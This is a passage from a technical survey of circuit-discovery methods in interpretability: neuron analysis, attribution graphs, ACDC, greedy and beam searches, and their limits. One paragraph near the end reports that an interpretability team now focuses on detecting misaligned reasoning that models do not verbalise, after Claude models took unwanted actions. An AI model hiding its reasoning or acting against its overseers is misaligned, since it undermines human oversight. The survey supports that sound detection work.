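In one case where the neurons did have readable roles, the researchers asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons. Using automatically written descriptions, they picked 23 with especially clear meanings and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name another state's capital. In most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Individual neurons can therefore have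 clear, strong effects, but the researchers chose the 23 for their clarity, and the other 234 remain largely unexplained. They list the number of neurons in a reasonably complete circuit as a limitation of the method.

### The wider case for neurons

By late 2026 the argument had moved beyond circuit size to whether neurons are hard to interpret. The interpretability company Goodfire published two pieces arguing that they are not. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and a neuron may do different things on each side. Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated responses grew out of one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself",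 which does not contain "iy". He calls the estimate preliminary, and it depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) followed this with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in these MLPs to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also used AI agents to describe each neuron they studied. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text will rarely be about the right subject. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and substituted activations predicted from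 its description alone. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone.

This helps with a neuron that responds to four unrelated things only if a researcher can tell which response matters. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream on a particular input. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for a question about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for one about a Gospel written by John. In both cases it promotes the token "John". In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron with several meanings therefore usually has only one of them on a given input, and a circuit traced on that input can show which.

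The Goodfire sparsity figure comes from a single model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. Even the lower figure is nearly three times the 7.8 per cent that Tigges and colleagues had kept. Because larger models have more neurons, the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold. This weakens the claim that neurons are sparse in general. It is less relevant to circuits, because both studies choose a new set of neurons for every token and measure prediction of all kinds of text, while a circuit is a set chosen for one behaviour.

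Another reply draws on *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), which argues that how interpretable a neuron looks depends on the prompts researchers study, and that the research is meant to explain behaviour nobody expected. A description that fits a neuron's strongest activations on ordinary text could fail on the unusual inputs that matter, so good average scores for neuron descriptions don't show whether the descriptions hold in the hardest cases. The objection applies to SAE features too, since people label them from the same kind of examples.

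The evidence from practical use is mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SHIFT compares neurons with learned features more directly, but the neurons that did badly there were output coordinates, so the result doesn't show how internal MLP neurons would perform.

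Learned features still have one clear advantage over neurons because they also cover attention outputs and the residual stream. No nonlinear function acts separately on each coordinate in those components, so there is less reason to expect single coordinates to be meaningful. In subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, attention has to carry the subject's number past several other words, and a circuit made only of MLP neurons leaves that step out.

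## Tracing chains backward from the output

Researchers can build a circuit by tracing its connections backward. They start from the output, or from a late feature they want to explain, and find the earlier features that contribute most to it. They repeat this for those features until they reach the words of the prompt. When they select features by threshold, they instead score every feature first and work out the connections afterwards.

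Dunefsky and colleagues built such a search in 2024 for models in which transcoders replace the MLP layers. To score the connection from one feature to a later feature t within the same token, they multiply the earlier feature's activation by a fixed weight. This weight is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector with t's encoder vector, e_t.

A feature can also receive information from earlier tokens through attention. The contribution of token p through one attention head is

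α (Wᵀe_t) · x_p

Here α is the head's attention weight on token p, x_p is that token's residual stream before the layer, and W is the matrix that combines the head's value and output steps. The search holds α fixed at its value from the model's run. The vector Wᵀe_t then serves as an encoder vector at token p, so the search can continue with the features that contributed to x_p.

A similar product shows which tokens would activate a feature directly. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of an early GPT-2 small feature by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for surnames, mainly Polish ones. They could guess this without reading any text that activated the feature.

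### Keeping the best N paths

Following every path back to the input is impractical because if each feature had 50 active inputs, there would be over 300 million five-step paths. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore search greedily. In each round, they extend every current path by one step and keep the N paths with the highest attribution. A path's attribution is the activation of its earliest feature multiplied by all the weights along the path.

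In an invented example, feature T has an activation of 10, and A, B and C contribute 5, 3 and 2 to it. The search keeps two paths per round.

| Round | Path | Attribution | Result with N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → T | 5 | Kept |
| 1 | B → T | 3 | Kept |
| 1 | C → T | 2 | Dropped |
| 2 | D → A → T | 4 | Kept |
| 2 | D → B → T | 2 | Kept |
| 2 | E → A → T | 1 | Dropped |
| 2 | F → B → T | 1 | Dropped |
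| 2 | G → C → T | 7 | Never computed |
| 2 | H → C → T | −5 | Never computed |

If D has an activation of 2, the weight from D to A is 1, and the weight from A to T is 2, then the path from D through A to T has an attribution of 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The strongest path starts at G. The search misses it because H almost cancels G's effect on C, which makes C look unimportant in the first round. With N = 3, the search would have found it.

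The last step merges the paths into a graph. The connection from A to T lies on two of the kept paths, with attributions of 5 and 4. A's contribution includes what A received from D, so the 4 is already part of the 5 and the connection scores 5, not 9. But D reaches T by two separate routes, so its score is 4 + 2 = 6.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compute the connections first and prune afterwards. They worked at Anthropic and studied its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model. For each prompt, they draw an attribution graph of the features that led to the next token.

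Chains can be traced with cross-layer transcoders, whose features take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens paths because models often amplify the same information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. Cross-layer transcoders also shortened the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can hide real steps. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other in turn.

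With transcoders in place of its MLPs, the research model gave the same top token as the original only about half the time. The test used tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a corrected copy of the model for each prompt. They add each layer's transcoder error back as a constant and freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The copy's output on that prompt then matches the original's exactly.

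Freezing these parts also makes the direct effects between features linear. The input to a feature t, before its activation function, becomes a sum:

h_t = Σₛ aₛ w(s → t)

The weight w(s → t) now covers every direct route from s to t, including routes through attention heads. Each term aₛ w(s → t) is one edge of the graph. The nodes are active features, token embeddings, error nodes and likely output tokens. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, a 2024 paper on linear graphs of SAE features, had used the same kind of linearity to find a circuit with one forward and one backward pass.

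### Influence and pruning

An edge shows only a direct effect, so Ameisen and colleagues also calculate how much each node influences the output through all paths together. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If P is the matrix of these shares, the influence matrix is

R = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

P contains the direct effects, P² the two-step paths, P³ the three-step paths, and so on. When several output tokens are likely, the method weights each one by its probability.

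In the example above, A, B and C supply 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of T's input. D supplies 0.8 of A's input and ⅔ of B's, so its influence on T is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × ⅔ = 0.6. G supplies 7/12 of C's input when signs are ignored, so its influence is 0.2 × 7/12, or about 0.12. Summing over all paths includes G, but the rescaling still ranks it low because C's inputs cannot have more influence through C than C itself has.

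To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together hold about 80 per cent of the total. They then keep the edges that hold about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. In the example, all the influences sum to 2.0, and D, A, B and C together hold 1.6, or exactly 80 per cent, so C stays in the graph while G and H are removed. In real graphs, the default settings reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold. They chose these thresholds by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and making the graph readable.

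They use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes:

- Input coverage is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and token embeddings, with influential nodes counting for more. The paper calls this "completeness", but it has nothing to do with the criterion of that name proposed by Wang and colleagues.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to token embeddings without starting at an error node.

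If E and H in the example are error nodes and D, F and G are token embeddings, input coverage is 0.91 and the replacement score is 0.82. The replacement score is lower because input coverage counts every explained step, even on a path that starts at an error.

For one representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", input coverage was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. Ordinary transcoders had almost the same input coverage, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Even in the better graph, about two fifths of the influence came from error nodes.

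Pruned nodes also count as errors, so the scores measure how much a smaller graph leaves out. The figures below are for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Influence kept | Nodes | Input coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The published diagrams are simpler still. Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand and show the groups they find most interesting. They chose not to measure whether these diagrams are sufficient, and the diagrams often omit dull but necessary features, such as those that detect that a prompt is a maths problem.

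### Checking a graph in the original model

An attribution graph describes the corrected copy, which may work differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test the graph's main steps by changing features in the original model and measuring the effect on later features and the output.

One test used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph had one pathway for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6. The test supports the separate pathways, but not the explanation that the model adds the remaining digit to itself.

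These checks are limited evidence for the graph. The researchers froze the attention weights during the interventions, so a feature's direct effect on the next one was almost certain to match the graph. Only the effects further along the chain really tested it. The researchers also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and they often had to push features well below zero to change the answer.

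Their broader measurements are more informative. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and compared its effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also disturbed the corrected copy and the original in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is better evidence for short chains than for long ones.

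### Expanding the most influential feature first

Finding all the inputs to one feature takes one backward pass, so building the full graph for a long prompt can take a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore sometimes build only the most influential part. They keep a list of the features they have discovered and repeatedly find the inputs to the most influential one they have not yet processed.

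Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, use this approach on FLUX.1, a model that generates an image by removing noise in several steps. Their graphs explain one transcoder feature at one position and one step, not the whole image. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Compute all the inputs to the target feature, and record those above a threshold.
2. Score each recorded feature by its connections to features already expanded, giving more weight to connections with features that strongly affect the target.
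3. Expand the features with the highest scores, record their inputs, and update the scores.
4. Stop after 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on one H100 processor.

Features not expanded by the end become a separate kind of error node, so the graph shows how much remains unexplained because of the limited budget.

Unlike the path search, this procedure keeps weaker features on the list. In the earlier example, if it expanded one feature at a time, it would expand T first, then A, D, B and C, and would find G on the fifth backward pass. With a budget of four passes, it would miss G too.

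An image feature can be active at many positions, so these graphs typically start with about 10,000 nodes. Mazur and colleagues combine the nodes for the same feature at different positions, which leaves about 900 to 1,000. They then prune the graph, keeping the nodes that account for 80 per cent of the influence and the edges that account for 98 per cent. Pruning reduces the nodes about 2.4-fold and the edges about tenfold, much less than in the language models. Combining positions can hide effects that cancel each other out.

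They tested the graphs by changing features while the model generated images. In one experiment, they tried to correct the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features that were merely active at the same time. This is useful evidence that the connections help identify causes. The case studies came from an exploratory search through about 150 graphs, so they don't show how often a graph leads to a successful intervention.

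### Why an attention head looks where it does

Freezing attention leaves out part of the explanation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this answer to the earlier word "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word instead of another. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list and omits the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this makes some graphs essentially useless.

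Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, responded by breaking down the attention scores themselves. Before the softmax, a head's score is a product of the residual streams at two tokens. If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms for offsets and errors

Here fᵢ and gⱼ are feature strengths at the attending token and the earlier token, vᵢ and vⱼ are the features' directions, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for each head. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so they know which heads to examine.

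For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads gave higher attention scores to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. The researchers weakened the aunt-or-uncle features on the word "Sally", but only where these heads calculated their attention scores. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". In the multiple-choice question, the heads gave higher scores to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and interventions supported this explanation.

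The solution has drawbacks. A path between distant layers can pass through many combinations of heads, so Kamath and colleagues put SAE features at every layer to break the paths into single steps. But SAE features, unlike transcoder features, do not make the effects through MLPs linear, so the edges may apply only to the prompt under study. The method also explains the score of one token at a time, whereas the softmax makes tokens compete, so researchers still have to work out by hand why a head ignored the others. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead finds a few interpretable directions directly in the joint space of queries and keys.

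### Where error nodes end the trace

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a chain that reaches one stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Transcoders are likely to do worst on such unusual text, which is also where people may most want an explanation.

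Better transcoders seem to reduce the problem, given the rise in the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61. Adding features also helps, but with diminishing returns. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and still left a normalised error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model's largest transcoder.

### Features that switch on or off

Attribution graphs normally include only the features that are active on the prompt, but inactive features can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers have to include the suppressed features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

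A similar problem arises when an intervention switches features on or off. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies this problem in TopK SAEs, which keep the k highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. Suppose k = 2 and three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, a graph that considers only the active features predicts strengths of 5.0, 2.8 and 0. But the third feature now scores higher than the second and replaces it, so the actual strengths are 5.0, 0 and 2.9. Li defines a feature's margin as the distance its score must move before the feature enters or leaves the selection.

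He used five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair on consecutive layers of a small Pythia model. At 512 positions in ordinary text, he zeroed each active feature in the earlier SAE and recomputed the later one. This changed which features the later SAE selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left accounted on average for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared size of the change.

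Li then compared the standard prediction with a "margin graph", which predicts the new scores of all the features and selects the top k again. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction of the change, and predicting no change gives an error of 1.

| SAEs | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M (deduplicated), layers 3 and 4 | 0.075 | 0.022 |

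The effect is much smaller with ReLU SAEs because their features rise gradually from zero instead of jumping. In the cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, each feature has its own threshold. A feature that crosses its threshold also jumps, but it does not push another out. Li did not test SAEs with such thresholds, so it is unclear how far his figures apply to Ameisen and colleagues' graphs.

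The margin graph was worse than the standard graph at predicting the model's behaviour. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Li inserted each graph's predicted feature strengths into the model and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true change. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the standard graph, and 0.237 for a prediction of no change. When one feature replaces another near the cutoff, the SAE's reconstruction changes more than the model's activation does, and a change in the error node makes up the difference. Li's test left out this correction because it held the error node fixed. His results therefore count more against using a TopK graph to predict which features will respond than against using it to predict the output, at least for the one task and pair of SAEs he tested.

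Small margins also make graphs harder to compare. Li trained SAEs on the same model from different random starts and translated one SAE's graph into another's features. The translation recovered 85 per cent of the original graph's squared size with all of the second SAE's features, but only 47 per cent with just the selected ones. Adding back the 10 per cent of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered about three quarters of the loss.

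### When an effect does not pass along the chain

In 2024 Aaron Mueller, the MIB benchmark's lead author, made the more general objection that C does not necessarily depend on A just because B depends on A and C depends on B. Suppose feature Y has an activation of 5, and the model gives a certain answer whenever Y is above 2. Removing an earlier feature X lowers Y to 3, so Y depends on X. Removing Y changes the answer, so the answer depends on Y. But removing X does not change the answer, because 3 is still above 2.

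Multiplying effects along a path assumes that each step passes on a proportional share of the change. This holds in the linear copy while the same features remain active, but not necessarily in the original model. A continuous metric reduces the problem, because the logit difference may fall when X is removed even if the answer stays the same. The problem remains if the metric has levelled off or if X affects the output through two routes that cancel.

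Testing a proposed chain requires ablating its first feature and measuring the final output, as well as checking each link. If the output doesn't change, the chain could still be real, because a backup component may have compensated for the ablation. The graph could also be correct in showing that the first feature supplied part of a later feature's activation, even if the answer didn't depend on that part.

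### How the developers now rank this work

Two of the main teams behind these methods have since changed their priorities. One is Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the transcoder paper. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from ambitious reverse engineering and toward problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. It said it would judge progress by experiment.

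Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but that over the past year it had turned towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and the team has had to investigate cases in which Claude models took unwanted actions. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. This work still includes explaining why a model produced a particular output.

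## Adding and deleting components one at a time

Researchers who use thresholds or backward tracing choose a circuit from estimated effects and test it by ablation afterwards. Other searches run an ablation test at every step, so each decision reflects the components already added or deleted. These searches need far more computation, and researchers have mostly used them on attention heads, connections and neurons, not on learned features.

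### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the best-known of these searches, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It treats attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and decides which edges between them to keep:

1. Start with the whole network as the current circuit C, and order its nodes from the output back to the input.
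2. At each node, take one incoming edge e and replace the value it carries with its value on the patch input.
3. Delete e permanently if D(M ‖ C∖{e}) − D(M ‖ C) < τ, and otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

D is the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the full network M and those of the circuit, averaged over the prompts. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

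The rule compares the circuit with and without one edge, so small increases in divergence can add up. With τ = 0.01, a thousand deletions could raise the divergence by almost 10 even though each deletion passed the rule. The finished circuit therefore needs to be tested separately.

The main demonstration used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", after which GPT-2 small prefers two-digit endings above 17. Another team had already traced the circuit for this "Greater-Than" behaviour by hand. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. This is good evidence that ACDC did not pick up irrelevant edges, but weaker evidence that it found every important one, because Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits traced by hand probably leave out some important edges too.

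As a control, "Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" also tests ACDC and two rival methods on networks with reset weights, which cannot do the task. A method that finds a good circuit in such a network is probably fitting noise. The rival methods found such circuits to some extent, especially with zero ablation.

ACDC tends to miss components that work against the right answer. If the metric is the logit difference, deleting such a component improves the score, so ACDC always deletes it. On name completion, ACDC with this metric did not recover the heads that suppress the right answer. With the KL divergence, which counts any change in the output, it recovered them only at very low thresholds. Results also varied a good deal with the metric and the replacement values.

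### Why features need preselection

One pass through GPT-2 small takes about 32,000 tests, each of which runs the network on all the prompts. Trying another threshold means repeating the whole pass. This is slow but possible for a small model with coarse components.

A graph of features is much larger. The 10,700 or more candidate features per example that Li and Subramani found in Gemma-2-2B could form at least 57 million pairs. Many pairs have no edge, since a feature cannot affect an earlier layer or an earlier token. But even if only a tenth of the pairs had edges, a computer running 100 tests a second would need 16 hours to test them for one example at one threshold. If attribution first reduced the candidates to 200 features, there would be at most 19,900 edges, and testing them would take just over three minutes.

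Deleting whole features instead of edges takes only one test per feature, or about two minutes for all 10,700. The search becomes slow again if it has to retest features.

Preselection by attribution limits what a search can find, because it drops backup features and deletion tests cannot bring them back.

Researchers can also use ablation to preselect components. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, searched for attention heads in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. They ablated all the heads in five neighbouring layers at a time and kept as candidates only the heads in the layers where this did the most damage. They then removed all the candidates and restored random subsets, starting with half of the candidates. If the worst of ten subsets fell short of the target, they discarded all its heads. Otherwise they halved the subset size, stopping at ten heads.

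This method takes few tests because it discards heads in groups, but it can discard a useful head that happens to be drawn with weak ones. The target was also low, at a quarter of the performance lost when all the candidates were missing. Chowdhary and colleagues wanted a set from which any ten heads would be enough, so their method keeps redundant heads that most other searches would remove.

### Adding first and pruning afterwards

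A search can also start with no components and add the most useful one at each step. In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) did this for a small transformer that predicts a radar signal from recordings of a person's movements. Its components are 18 attention heads and MLPs. They wanted to know which components make the model follow the Doppler law, under which the frequency shift is proportional to the person's speed towards or away from the radar.

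They multiplied these speeds by a factor α, which should multiply the average predicted frequency by α as well. If r(α) is the factor by which the model's prediction actually changes, their score is approximately

score = 1 − Σ(r(α) − α)² / Σα²

The sums run over values of α from −1.16 to 1.16. The intact model scored 0.988, where 1 is perfect. Testing a circuit meant running the model on the original movements with the circuit's components set to their values from the altered movements.

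The search aims first for 30 per cent of the intact score, then 40, and so on up to 90. For each target it does the following:

1. Start from the circuit found for the previous target.
2. Test every component outside the circuit, and add the one that raises the score most. Repeat until the circuit reaches the target.
3. Go through the newly added components in a random order, and delete one whenever the circuit still reaches the target without it. Continue until no more deletions pass.
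4. Repeat step 3 from the same starting point with other random orders, eight in all, and keep the smallest result.

The table shows the circuits it found. Necessity played no part in the search, and the researchers measured the last column only afterwards.

| Target | Components | Share of intact score recovered | Fall in score when the circuit is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–50% | 3 | 50% | 1.89 |
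| 60% | 4 | 65% | 2.43 |
| 70% | 5 | 76% | 3.08 |
| 80% | 6 | 82% | 3.19 |
| 90% | 9 | 91% | 3.50 |

The smallest circuit consists of an MLP and two attention heads, one attending mostly to the earliest moments of the recording and the other to the latest. This structure has a plausible interpretation, since estimating a speed requires comparing positions at two different times.

The small circuits look worse in these percentages than on the faithfulness scale defined earlier, because the percentages are measured from a score of 0. A model that did not respond to the change in speed would have r(α) = 1 throughout and, with evenly spread values of α, would score about −2.2. Measured from −2.2, the three-component circuit has a faithfulness of about 0.85 and the nine-component circuit about 0.97. Because the baseline is so far below 0, removing a circuit can lower the score by more than 0.988.

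Testing the candidates again after each addition can change which ones the search chooses. When the researchers tested components alone, head 5 of the part that processes time did better than heads 0, 2 and 4. But the search chose those three and left out head 5, because they helped more when combined with the components already chosen.

Pruning never retests the components kept for earlier targets. One of the first three could have become redundant by the time the circuit had nine, and the search would not have removed it. The result is therefore irreducible only in the sense that none of the latest additions can be removed. In a network this small, researchers could determine whether the whole circuit is irreducible by testing all 262,144 subsets of components.

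Choosing nine of 18 components takes 126 tests, not counting pruning. Choosing 100 of 10,700 features the same way would take more than a million, so this search also needs preselection.

### Keeping several candidates at once

Greedy search, which adds the best component at each step, can build a larger circuit than necessary. Suppose feature A alone recovers 0.5 of the metric, B recovers 0.4 and C recovers 0.1. B and C together recover all of it, but A with either of the others recovers only 0.6. Greedy search picks A first and then needs all three features. Beam search can avoid this by keeping several partial circuits at each size. If it keeps two, it retains {A} and {B} after the first step and finds {B, C} in the second.

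In October 2026, Korznikov and colleagues used beam search to find circuits of MLP neurons in their small transformer trained on children's stories. They set every neuron outside the circuit to zero. They ranked the neurons by their effect on the probability of one next token, then added them to the circuit, up to a limit of 50. Only eight neurons per layer are active at each token, so a ten-token prompt activates at most 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons. The model's design therefore narrows the set of candidates considerably before the search begins.

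They ran the search on 16 prompts. With 20 neurons, 14 of the circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.95. Removing the circuit cut the token's probability at least fivefold for 11 of the 16, and only ten passed both tests. The median circuit needed 12 neurons to reach a faithfulness of 0.95, but the prompts varied widely:

| Next token | Neurons needed for faithfulness of 0.95 | Complement score at that size | Complement score with 20 neurons |
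|---|---|---|---|
| better | 10 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| eat | 11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| read | 10 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| door | 49 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but the model kept 91 per cent of the token's probability without them. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that other pathways support the same token.

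That is probably true, but probabilities exaggerate the redundancy. The intact model gave "mirror" a probability of 99.9 per cent, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. Without the three neurons, the probability fell to about 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1. The neurons therefore contributed a lot of evidence for "mirror", although the model could still predict the word without them.

Removing 11 random neurons left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged. This is a weak control because most randomly chosen neurons are already off.

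### Searching for what breaks an attention score

The searches described so far look for a set that is enough to produce a behaviour, whereas *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, February 2026) looks for a set whose removal stops an attention head from attending to a particular token. The method splits each head's query-key matrix into separate directions by singular value decomposition. Each candidate for the set, called a signal, is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions, rather than an SAE feature or a whole head. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 candidates.

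The contributions of all the signals add up exactly to the head's attention scores before the softmax. The search uses this to avoid running the network again:

1. Estimate each signal's effect on the attention weight once, using integrated gradients.
2. Remove the signal with the highest estimate, and recalculate the softmax exactly.
3. Repeat until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation.

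Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and three signals give the first token a lead of 3, 2 and 1 points. The total lead of 6 gives the first token an attention weight of 0.998. Removing the largest signal lowers the weight only to 0.95, and removing the next lowers it to 0.73. With a threshold of 0.8, the search stops there and returns two signals.

With two tokens, this procedure always finds the smallest set, because the attention weight depends only on the total lead. With more tokens it may not, because a signal can affect several competing tokens at once and the ranking stays fixed while the attention weights change. The search also has no pruning step to check whether each removal was necessary.

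Franco and colleagues apply the search to one head at a time, starting with those that directly affect the answer and working backward. For name completion, circuits in Gemma-2-2B averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the earlier method, which used a linear approximation to the softmax and chose components and directions separately.

Searching for a set of signals whose removal breaks a behaviour can reveal backups. If either of two signals can hold the head's attention, the search has to remove both, so both appear in the explanation, whereas a search for a sufficient set could stop after finding one. However, the search stops when the head's attention changes, and attention may shift without changing the model's prediction, so the effect on the output needs a separate test. When the researchers removed some of the signals, performance on name completion often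 changed measurably.

### Why the order of deletion matters

Consider a network with the output

y = max(a, min(b, c))

where a, b and c all equal 1. The output is 1 if a is present, or if b and c both are. Ablation sets a component to 0, and a circuit passes if the output stays at 1. Two orders of deletion lead to different circuits:

| Order | First deletion | Second deletion | Third deletion | Circuit |
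|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a passes | b fails | c fails | {b, c} |
| b, a, c | b passes | a fails | c passes | {a} |

Both circuits are irreducible, since neither can lose a member and still pass, but only {a} is the smallest circuit that passes. A researcher can't tell from either circuit alone that the network has a second way to produce the same output.

ACDC usually tests edges from later layers first. If a were in a late layer and b and c in earlier ones, ACDC would delete a and end with the larger circuit. Conmy and colleagues found that the order of a node's incoming edges affected their results in one case, on a task of continuing repeated text.

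Chen and colleagues attribute this to OR gates, where a search can delete all but one edge and the search order determines which one remains. Their measurements on GPT-2 small's name-completion task fit this explanation. Removing one edge from an OR gate had little effect, while removing one edge from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two.

Trying several random orders makes finding {a} more likely. In the example, four of the six possible orders end at {a}, so the chance that eight random orders all miss it is about 1 in 6,600. The chance of success can be much lower in a larger network. If there were 50 separate pairs like b and c, each able to produce the output, a random order would end at {a} only about one time in eight, and eight random orders would all miss it about a third of the time.

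A search that starts from an empty circuit would find {a} at once, because a is the only component that has an effect alone. But if a did not exist, adding b or c alone would have no effect, so each would look the same as a useless component. Deletion avoids this problem with AND, because removing either b or c immediately breaks the output.

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* found that a circuit can meet all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria (faithfulness, completeness and minimality) and still contain a smaller circuit that meets them too. It also found that removing components makes some incomplete circuits complete.

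### What a search can guarantee

Trying to delete each component once does not guarantee an irreducible circuit. Suppose a, b and c add 1.0, −0.6 and 3.0 to a metric, and a circuit passes if its total is within 0.7 of the full total of 3.4. Deleting a leaves 2.4, which fails, so a stays. Deleting b leaves 4.0, which passes, so b is removed. Deleting c as well would leave 1.0, which fails, so the first round ends with {a, c}. A second round would delete a, because c alone gives 3.0, which passes.

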